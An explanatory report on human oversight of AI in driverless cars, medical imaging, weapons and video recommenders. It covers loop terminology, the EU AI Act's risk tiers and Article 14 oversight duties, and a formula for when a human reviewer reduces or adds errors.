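# Human oversight of AI in cars, medicine and weapons, compared with recommender systems

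## What human oversight is, and four uses of AI compared

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and correct, override or stop it. Some uses of AI require a person at hand while the system runs, while others run with nobody watching. Four decisions illustrate this range.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo's account of the crash, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which records that the car carried no safety operator.

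Hospital software flags a shadow on a head scan as a possible bleed and attaches a probability. A radiologist looks at the image, agrees or disagrees, and signs a report. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use this as a worked example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and note that a fully automated version could leave people with very little to do.

In an example from *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a targeting system proposes a strike and a commander decides against it. The paper is about how law puts people into automated decisions or keeps them out.

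When an app picks the next video, it uses a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. No one at the company checks the choice before the video starts.

### Oversight and control

Engineers, lawyers and managers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two, drawing on older writing about how boards supervise companies. They describe control as action before or during operation that is meant to prevent failures. Oversight mostly detects failures, repairs them or changes the incentives behind them, and it often comes afterwards or from higher up. Their example of control without a human watcher is an engine's fuel injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to follow, so engineers set its limits beforehand.

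Most regulators mean something wider by oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that somebody holds the job and is trained for it, and they measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. The wider sense suits a comparison of cars with clinics because it covers both a driver who grabs the wheel and an auditor who reads the logs. "Control" then has the narrower meaning of actual power to determine what the system does, whether a person holds that power at the time or engineers built it in earlier.

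People can advise on an algorithm without having the power to change how it is used. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but, as the EDPS notes, the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### In, on and out of the loop

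A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot take an action until that person approves it. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene. Humans are *out of the loop* when no one watches or approves individual actions, and people control the system through design, testing and later review.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If a radiologist never signs, no report goes out, so the radiologist is a gate. If the safety driver in a test car never touches the wheel, the car keeps going, so the driver is a switch. On a widely used scale of automation from 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited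 time to veto. Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats this as one more small step, although the person's silence now allows the action instead of blocking it.

Each arrangement has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest form of oversight but also the slowest, and notes that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises. Monitoring keeps the system fast but depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. People who only set objectives and review aggregate results can oversee a very large system, but they learn of harm to an individual late.

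Baum and Laux define oversight more strictly than most. They treat a person who must approve each output as a working part of the process, and count as an overseer only someone positioned outside it who is prepared and able to intervene. That seems too strict for everyday speech, since a radiologist who forms her own view of the scan before signing is surely checking the software, though they do allow one person to hold both roles. But they are right to warn that a person who clicks "approve" all day without judging anything is in the loop by definition but isn't overseeing the system. One reason this happens is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss its errors, because the machine produced it.

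The level of risk alone can't determine which form of oversight to use. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves the person in the loop for high-risk and medium-risk settings and the person on the loop for low-risk ones. This scheme fails for emergency braking, which is about as high-risk as a decision gets, because a car that waited for approval would hit the pedestrian.

### Before, during and afterwards

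People can also oversee a system before it runs, by testing it and setting its limits, while it runs, by watching it, or afterwards, by reading the records and changing what it does next. EDPS regards oversight while the system runs as the most consequential, because a person can then still act before an output takes effect. Baum and Laux count oversight as real-time whenever a person can still do this, however much time has passed. If a hospital holds a day's reports until someone has reviewed the batch, the reviewer can still stop a bad one, whereas an audit of reports that doctors have already acted on can only improve later ones.

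In the braking case nobody can step in at the decisive moment, but Baum and Laux note that a person may still set the sensitivity or trigger distance in advance. The Santa Monica crash shows why this earlier stage matters. Waymo estimates from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, but that estimate concerns the last second. NHTSA is investigating the approach, and whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby. People can decide weeks ahead how slowly a car should pass a school at that hour. NTSB, the US safety board that investigates crashes, opened its own inquiry to issue recommendations, which is oversight after the event.

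All of these kinds of oversight can apply at once to the head-scan software. In Gaube and colleagues' example, the radiologist corrects one patient's report, a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the software's performance, a committee restricts its use to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it.

### The four uses side by side

The table compares the four decisions on features that affect whether a person can usefully step in. The entries describe typical cases and are rough, especially for the video app, where the harm from a single choice is hard to isolate.

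| | Car brakes for a pedestrian | Software flags a scan | System proposes a strike | App picks the next video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to intervene** | About a second | Minutes for a suspected bleed; hours or days for a routine scan | Minutes to days for a planned target; seconds against an incoming rocket | Almost none before the video starts; weeks or months for a pattern of choices |
| **Severity of one error** | Up to death | From a needless repeat scan to a missed bleed and death | Deaths, possibly many | Usually a wasted minute; occasionally worse for a vulnerable viewer |
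| **Reversibility** | None after impact | Often good, until treatment or delay does damage | None | Easy for one video; harder for habits built over months |
| **Number of decisions** | Continuous, in every car on the road | One or a few per patient | From a handful to a great many, depending on the campaign | Every few seconds or minutes, for every viewer |
| **Who bears the harm** | Pedestrians, other road users, passengers | The patient | People at the target, civilians among them | The viewer, sometimes other people |
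| **Did they agree to the risk?** | Passengers, by taking the ride; pedestrians did not | To the scan, often without knowing about the software | Civilians did not | They accepted the terms of service, usually without knowing how the app chooses |

You can't work out one row of the table from another. Mistakes with the car and the scan can both kill, but a person has about a second to step in with the car and at least minutes with the scan. The time also varies among weapons. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2016 count in which more than thirty states had air, rocket and missile defence systems that could fire by themselves under human supervision, and shooting down a rocket allows far less time than planning an attack on a building. Whether people agreed to the risk does not follow from its severity either. A patient at least chose the hospital, but the child in Santa Monica had no say about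 the taxi.

High stakes alone do not determine whether real-time human oversight helps. A driverless taxi carries passengers through a city, while a doctor signs a routine report on a normal scan. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) recommends oversight proportionate to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk is high. That is sensible, but a more formal process need not require a person to approve each action. For the taxi, it might mean harder tests before release and quicker investigation after a crash.

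Even a person in the driving seat may do little to prevent a crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car travelling at 40 mph killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) reports that the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, but Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving and had not built the system to alert the safety driver. She reached for the wheel just before impact and braked about a second later, after the car had hit Herzberg. The crash shows that Uber's arrangement for human oversight failed on that road, but not what an attentive driver could have done, because police thought the safety driver had most likely been watching a television show.

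### Which loop?

People often do not know what "the loop" is, partly because of its history. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three sources: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person supplies feedback for training.

The larger problem is deciding what a decision includes. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator. If the task is to move the car to a requested floor, no human has been in the loop since elevator operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop on every ride. The same problem has graver consequences with a missile. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card made with the UK defence laboratory Dstl, uses the example of the AMRAAM,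 an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and works out how to intercept. A human is therefore in the loop for the launch but not for the final approach.

Defining the loop too widely or too narrowly can mislead. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the idea of a human in the loop to cover requirements, design, deployment, use and governance. This includes people who do shape the outcome, but every AI system has designers, so under this definition every system has a human in the loop, and the phrase no longer distinguishes a driverless taxi from a taxi with a driver. Crootof and colleagues describe the opposite risk. The Red Cross proposed defining autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets, which drew attention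 away from the people who build and run software that only recommends targets, though their work can be just as lethal.

The remedy is to name the loop every time, as this report does below whenever it says a person is in, on or out of the loop. For a weapon, the loop may be one shot, one mission or the approval of the weapon as a product. For a car, it may be one press of the brake, one trip or the permit to operate in a city. For a medical scan, it may be one report or the regulator's clearance of the software. In the video app, a viewer who taps a thumbnail is in the loop for choosing what plays next, but out of the loop for picking those few thumbnails from millions.

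### Two questions about the person

Arguments about oversight often shift between whether a person improves the outcome and whether a person must decide even if that doesn't improve the outcome. Evidence that settles the first question may not settle the second.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. Human review seems to have greatly reduced the error rate, though it remained shockingly high. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap is not an exact measure of what reviewers contributed.

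Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to fill, and correcting errors is only one. A person may be there to give reasons, to respect the dignity of whoever the decision affects, to take the blame, to slow things down, or to keep a job. Some of these roles can make the system less accurate, and a lawmaker might accept that. Chesterman finds that the main worry differs by field. For driverless cars it is managing risk, for weapons it is the morality of letting a machine choose to kill, and for public authorities that let algorithms decide it is legitimacy. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. On Chesterman's view, making driverless cars safer would answer most of the objection to them, but making autonomous weapons more accurate would leave much of the objection to them unanswered.

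Medicine falls somewhere in between, since patients want the right diagnosis and may also want a doctor who answers for it. Hardly anyone thinks a person must choose each clip in a video app. A separate question is whether people should set the ranking software's objective and check its effects on viewers over a year, which would mean overseeing the whole product.

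## How laws sort AI uses into risk tiers

No one could assign a trained overseer to every spam filter, so a legislature that wants human oversight of AI has to choose which systems require it. Legislatures usually do this with risk tiers, legal classes of AI uses that each carry a common set of duties. The European Union built its AI Act, in force since August 2024, around such tiers, and one of them requires human oversight. Much of the European debate about which systems need human oversight is therefore about whether a system belongs in that tier.

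### From banned uses to unregulated ones

*AI Act*, an overview page by the European Commission, lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping pictures from the internet to build facial-recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Human oversight does not make any of these practices legal.

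Next come high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell and use, but only under strict duties, human oversight among them.

The law also imposes transparency duties. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine or something a machine made. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the examples of a customer-service chatbot, which must display a notice when the conversation starts, and a shop that estimates customers' ages from their faces, which must put up a sign at the entrance. Diagrams usually show these duties as a tier below high risk, which is slightly misleading because a high-risk system that talks to people must meet both sets of duties.

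All other AI uses are minimal risk. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts most AI in this class, for which the Act adds almost no requirements beyond a general duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. Software that picks the next video is normally in this class.

### Products and their safety components

Article 6 of the Act gives two routes into the high-risk tier. The route in Article 6(1) runs through product law, and a system takes it only if it meets two conditions together:

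- The system is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I (lifts, toys, medical devices, cars, aircraft and so on), or is such a product itself.
- Those laws require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, meaning that an outside body checks it before sale.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it follows official technical standards, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still treat the product as high-risk.

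A component is a "safety component" if its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A clear example is a camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone walks into its cell. A component also counts, whatever the provider intends, if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

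Under the failure test, software can be a safety component even if it was built for another purpose. A carmaker may sell lane assistance as a comfort feature, but the Commission's draft counts it as a safety component because the software can steer into another car. Software that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy is also a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault could produce carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. Software that only learns a family's habits and schedules the heating is not, because the worst it can do is leave them cold or raise the bill. A music recommender inside a connected toy is not a safety component under either test.

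The draft puts limits on what counts as danger. Damage to reputation, purely financial loss and inconvenience don't qualify, and the failure has to be more than a theoretical possibility. But harm to health does include psychological trauma that seriously impairs a person's daily life, so the recommender in the toy isn't exempt because its possible harms are mental. It is exempt because the Commission sees no danger in its malfunctioning. (A recommender that harms people while working exactly as designed fits neither meaning comfortably.)

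In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added much of this to the Act itself. It excludes systems that companies use solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies. The law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes this as a narrowing. The change looks small, since lane assistance and the gas appliance are classified the same way under the new wording.

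### The list of sensitive uses

The other route, in Article 6(2), is the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within these areas, only the uses that the annex spells out count, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating a person's credit or deciding which emergency call gets an ambulance first.

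Even a listed use can leave the tier under Article 6(3), if the system does one of four modest jobs:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting school applications by the grade the child is applying for.
- **Improving the result of work a person has finished**, for instance by flagging contradictions in a written decision.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, provided that it doesn't replace or influence the person's assessment without proper human review.
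- **Preparing for an assessment**, for example by finding the legal provisions a benefits officer will need.

These exceptions all cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome. According to the European Commission, software that files the documents in a visa application into fixed folders can be exempt, but if it also marks some of them as "less useful" it is high-risk, because it has begun to shape what the official thinks. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, can never use the exceptions. Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

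Under the May 2026 draft, a high-risk system stays high-risk if a company adds a person who signs off each result, because the tier depends on the system's purpose and a reviewer does not change that purpose. The degree of human involvement can only serve as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement of finished work.

The draft guidance's rule that human oversight doesn't take a system out of the high-risk tier seems right, because high-risk status is what obliges a company to make that oversight effective. If oversight took a system out of the tier, a company could escape the obligation by hiring an overseer, and the cheapest way to comply would be to have someone click "approve" all day. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe objects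 that the draft doesn't follow its own rule. The group says several of the worked examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the tier, and that the Commission underplays automation bias. Article 6(3) makes this mistake tempting because one of its exceptions mentions "proper human review", and someone will have to judge what counts as proper.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They appear to have still been a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

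### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

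The article also requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and to interpret its output correctly. She must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. She must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

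Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a person on the loop can satisfy it as well as a person in the loop. The one exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

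The requirement about automation bias is the weakest of the set. Knowing that you tend to trust the machine doesn't stop you from trusting it, and Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors an overseer should catch. A hospital could comply with Article 14 by providing a good manual, a training day and a stop button, and still have reviewers who miss most of the software's errors.

### Where Article 14 applies, and when

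As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first finished standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

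A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule applies to the product model rather than to each unit sold, so a hospital could buy scan-reading software in 2030 that never had to meet Article 14, because the first copy went on sale early in 2028 and the design has stayed the same. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

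The bigger gap comes from the structure of Annex I. For products under the laws in Section A, such as toys and lifts, the high-risk requirements apply directly. For products under the laws in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, only a handful of the Act's articles apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. So the lane-assistance software can be classified as a high-risk AI system while its maker has no obligations under Article 14. The high-risk requirements affect cars only indirectly, through Article 109 of the *EU AI Act*, which obliges the Commission to take them into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under the EU's vehicle-safety regulation. This leaves the Commission a good deal of room to decide what to do about a car with no driver.

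The July 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but machinery remains more closely tied to the AI Act than cars are. The Commission must update the machinery rules with requirements that reflect Article 14 and the articles around it, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. The amending regulation deletes only machinery from that list and still cites the two medical-device regulations as examples of laws on it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, still puts medical devices on the August 2028 timetable. They may not stay in Section A, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate reform of device law, to move them to Section B as well. The amended Act also lets the Commission lift particular high-risk requirements where a Section A law already gives equal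 protection, and the Commission must specify those cases by August 2027.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds it. The legislators said they did this because international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. If an army lends a system to the police, the Act applies to that use.

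Article 14 applies directly to only one of the four decisions from the previous section. The software that flags a possible bleed on a head scan is high-risk, with full duties from August 2028, because it is a medical device of a kind that needs an outside check. The braking software is also high-risk, but its duties are left to vehicle law. The targeting system is excluded, and the video app is minimal risk. The braking software and the targeting system are the two uses most likely to kill a bystander, but Article 14 doesn't apply directly to them because vehicle regulation and the law of armed conflict already covered them. A use's tier in the AI Act therefore depends on both how risky it is and whether another body of law already governed it.

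### Two schemes that weigh the software's influence

Medical regulators had a tier system for software before the AI Act. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national device regulators, published a framework that ranks software by how serious the patient's situation is and how important the software's information is to the decision. Together, these two factors place the software in a category from I, the lowest impact, to IV.

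| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | IV | III | II |
| **Serious** | III | II | I |
| **Non-serious** | II | I | I |

In a critical situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or serious deterioration. "Treats or diagnoses" means that someone will act on the output immediately or soon. "Drives" covers aids to diagnosis and triage, and "informs" covers background information that no one will act on soon. On these definitions, software that moves a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's queue would be in category III, and software that diagnosed the bleed would be in category IV.

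The grid shows directly how human involvement affects risk, which the EU list handles only through its exceptions. Moving one column to the right, so that a clinician relies less on the software, lowers the category by one step in most rows. If a layperson uses software in a serious situation without a professional's support, the framework treats the situation as critical. A person's presence therefore affects the category, provided that the person is competent and really is making the decision. The weak point is that the manufacturer describes the software's role, and a tired doctor may follow software that is labeled as only "informing" decisions.

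The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act, but it has a test for the government's own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain protected interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and public services; health and safety; and critical infrastructure. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Agencies have to test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable, and offer people a way to appeal. The rules bind only federal agencies and exclude national security systems.

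As in the EU draft, an American system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But the words "principal basis" leave a loophole that the Commission has tried to close. An agency can argue, sometimes correctly, that its official weighs the software's score along with much else, so the score is not the principal basis. That argument would have failed for Michigan's MIDAS system, because for many claimants its output was the only basis. A reviewer who agrees with the software nearly every time is a harder case, and the memorandum gives no figure for how often an official must disagree before the judgment counts as the official's own.

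### Why sort at all

The AI Act's reasons for its list are clearest in Article 7, which sets out how the Commission may add to it. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already there. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging the risk. They include how widely people use the system, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether those people depend on the outcome because they can't reasonably opt out. Others are whether they are in a weak position towards the deployer, how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, how autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Two criteria can weigh against adding a use, namely the system's benefits and the protection that existing law already gives.

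These criteria explain fairly well why a video app and a benefits system belong in different tiers. Viewers depend little on a video app. They can close it if they dislike a run of videos, and in that sense they do some of the overseeing themselves. A person whose benefits claim is rejected by software can't take the claim to another state, so someone inside the agency has to be able to correct the decision. Reversibility affects when oversight should happen. An audit may be enough if an error can be undone later, but otherwise the check has to come before the harm. The criterion about existing law also helps explain why the Act leaves cars to vehicle regulators.

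When the Commission considers a whole class of uses, it may also take into account that people can normally override such systems. This is consistent with the rule that adding a human doesn't lower the tier, because that rule applies when a company classifies its own product. The company can't justify a lower tier by citing an overseer it has appointed.

The criteria in Article 7(2) don't show that a human overseer is the right remedy, because none of them measures whether a person would notice the errors in time.

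### The case against lists, and for them

Sorting AI uses by list means that nearly identical cases on either side of a boundary get very different treatment, because risk varies continuously while legal duties change abruptly. For example, two bakers might ask a bank for the same loan. If one trades in her own name, software that scores her credit is high-risk. If the other owns a company and personally backs its loan, the software that scores him is not high-risk under the European Commission's draft, because the borrower is the company. Similarly, software that looks for money laundering falls outside the law-enforcement category when an accounting firm runs it to meet its own legal obligations. It can fall inside when the police ask the firm to run it for them in a particular case, because the firm is then acting on their behalf. CDT Europe makes a similar complaint about schools. It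 wants software that assesses pupils during a course to be classed as high-risk, like software that marks the final exam.

Defenders of lists reply that a company has to know its duties before it sells anything. Under a sliding scale, it would have to estimate a product's harm before the product has users, and regulators in 27 countries would each estimate differently. With a closed list, the duties are the same everywhere. A list also limits compliance costs, because the documentation, testing and oversight requirements apply to a limited set of uses, and the Commission expects most systems even within the eight areas to fall outside it.

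That certainty has been slow to come. The Act required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by February 2026, but even the draft came out only in May. The European Union conceded in the preamble to its July amendments that missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Still, these are failures of preparation, and a sliding scale would have needed more guidance than a list.

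A more serious objection is that the tiers follow the provider's intended purpose, and people use software for things its maker never intended. For products, the failure test largely answers this, because it depends on what happens when a lane assistant fails, however it was marketed. Annex III has no such test, and its listed uses depend almost entirely on what the provider intends. The European Commission's draft tries to limit this problem. If a company presents a general-purpose system as good for everything, the draft treats the high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, even if the terms of service forbid them but the marketing suggests otherwise. A customer who turns an ordinary system to a listed use takes on the provider's duties. This rule covers deliberate repurposing fairly well, but does less about an employee who quietly pastes job applications into a chatbot.

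Lists also work badly for harm that is small for each person but large in total. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and companies naturally apply that to one decision at a time. If software wrongly refuses 1% of 10,000 loan applicants, and each refusal costs the applicant €1,000, the total harm is €100,000. If a video app makes ten billion choices a day, and one in a thousand wastes a tenth of a cent's worth of a viewer's time, the harm is €10,000 a day. The app's total passes the loan software's in under two weeks, although no single choice would merit a regulator's attention. Such sums may not mean much, since a minute lost by each of a million people isn't obviously as bad as two years lost by one person. That objection is weaker when the harm is concentrated, as it would be if a small share of teenage viewers became seriously ill.

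Article 7(2) would let the Commission count this kind of harm, because the number of people affected and the extent of use are both criteria. But a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and entertainment isn't one, so the Commission can't add video recommenders on its own authority. In 2023 the Parliament proposed listing the recommenders of the largest social networks, but the final Act left them out. In its first yearly review of the lists, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission judged any change premature but put addictive design and therapy chatbots among the things to watch. The European Union deals with the largest platforms mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act, whose risk assessments and audits cover the platform as a whole. The preamble to the July amendments refers to those platforms' potential to cause "complex and large societal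 harms", although their recommenders are in the minimal-risk tier.

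## When a human check reduces errors

An overseer who satisfies Article 14 can still miss the machine's errors or replace its correct answers with wrong ones. Whether she reduces the total number of errors depends on how often she does each and how often the machine is wrong. A short formula relates these three rates and explains much of why a human check helps in some sectors but not in others.

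### Four steps to catching an error

To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what it is, decide to overrule the machine, and act before the harm occurs. If she fails at any step, the error gets through, so her chances of success at each step multiply. A reviewer who succeeds at each step 88% of the time catches only about 60% of the errors.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured at which stage people's checks fail. They gave 36 programmers small tasks to complete with an AI coding agent, and in 71 cases the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. One program, for instance, added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

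In 65 of the 71 cases participants made some check beyond the compulsory one. But they tested something specific to the task in only 40 cases, for example by making a charge followed by an equal refund. Most of the rest reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look over its own code. The targeted checks exposed the defect in 35 cases, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39%. Participants failed most often at the first step, which was thinking of what to test.

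The participants mostly didn't know they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager can't find out whether oversight works by asking the overseers. (The 39% is not a constant of human nature either. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.)

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer needs. She must be able to change what the system does (causal power) and find out enough about the system and the situation (epistemic access). She also needs self-control and intentions that fit the role, meaning she aims to reduce the risk and not just clear her queue. Ofqual's advisory group on exam grades lacked causal power. Uber's safety driver had a brake pedal, but if the police were right that she was watching a television show, she wasn't paying attention.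 The employer controls much of this, because it decides what the overseer sees, what she may stop and how long her shift lasts.

### The error formula

Call the machine's error rate *e*, the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects *d*, and the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes *f*. Two kinds of error remain after her review: the machine's errors that she left alone, and the errors she made herself. Together they give

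final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The table shows two invented cases, each with 10,000 outputs. The reviewer of the more accurate machine is less watchful, for reasons explained below.

| | Machine wrong 10% of the time (*d* = 60%, *f* = 2%) | Machine wrong 1% of the time (*d* = 40%, *f* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 600 | 40 |
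| Errors she leaves | 400 | 60 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 180 | 198 |
| **Errors after review** | **580 (5.8%)** | **258 (about 2.6%)** |

Review cuts the errors of the 10% machine by almost half and more than doubles those of the 1% machine.

The check helps only if the reviewer removes more errors than she adds, that is, if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. This happens when the error rate *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). The break-even error rate is about 3.2% for the more watchful reviewer and 4.8% for the less watchful one.

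Review fails for the 1% machine mainly because the reviewer changes correct outputs, not because she is less watchful. Even if she caught all 100 errors, she would spoil 198 correct outputs and leave more errors than before. If she catches 40% of the errors (*d* = 40%), she reduces the total only if she wrongly changes fewer than about one correct output in 250. A reviewer of a very accurate machine therefore needs, above all, to leave correct answers alone. By contrast, almost any reviewer would have reduced the errors of Michigan's MIDAS system, because so few of the accusations it made on its own were correct.

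Zhong, in *Optimal Integration* (2025), turns this into a rule for deciding who should make the final decision. In his model, several decision makers handle a case in turn, and each can fix errors or introduce new ones. The one with the highest ratio of *d* to *f*, his measure of quality, should go last. That may not be a person. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) expected that it usually would be, given the state of AI at the time, but that judgment needs to be revisited for each task as AI improves.

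Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success for oversight: handover, error detection and synergy. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, so success depends on whether she is ready in time. In the formula, error detection depends mainly on *d*. Synergy, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone, requires both a high *d* and a low *f*.

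### Losses, costs and time

The formula counts all errors as equal, which they rarely are. Let *A* be the loss when a machine error gets through, *B* the loss when the reviewer spoils a correct output, and *c* the cost of one review. A review is worth doing if

*e* × *d* × *A* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *B* + *c*

For the head scan, suppose the software's errors are missed bleeds that each do €20,000 of harm, and the reviewer's own errors are needless repeat scans at €1,000 each. A review costs €50. With the software that has a 1% error rate and the less watchful reviewer, each review avoids €80 of harm on average and costs about €70, including the repeat scans. The review is barely worth doing, even though it raises the error rate from 1% to 2.6%. If the software's errors were false alarms that also cost €1,000, the same review would avoid only €4 of harm. A hospital therefore can't decide whether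 to keep a reviewer from an accuracy figure alone.

A person on the loop corrects an error only if she acts before the harm, so *d* must be reduced by the share of cases in which she is too late. If she is always too late, the left side of the inequality is zero, but *c* remains. The system waits for a person in the loop, so she can't be late in this sense, but the delay must be counted in *c*.

When a car is about to hit a pedestrian, both versions fail because the four steps take more than a second and the car can't wait even that long. Engineers knew about such cases long before driverless cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She added that engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't provide such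 a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

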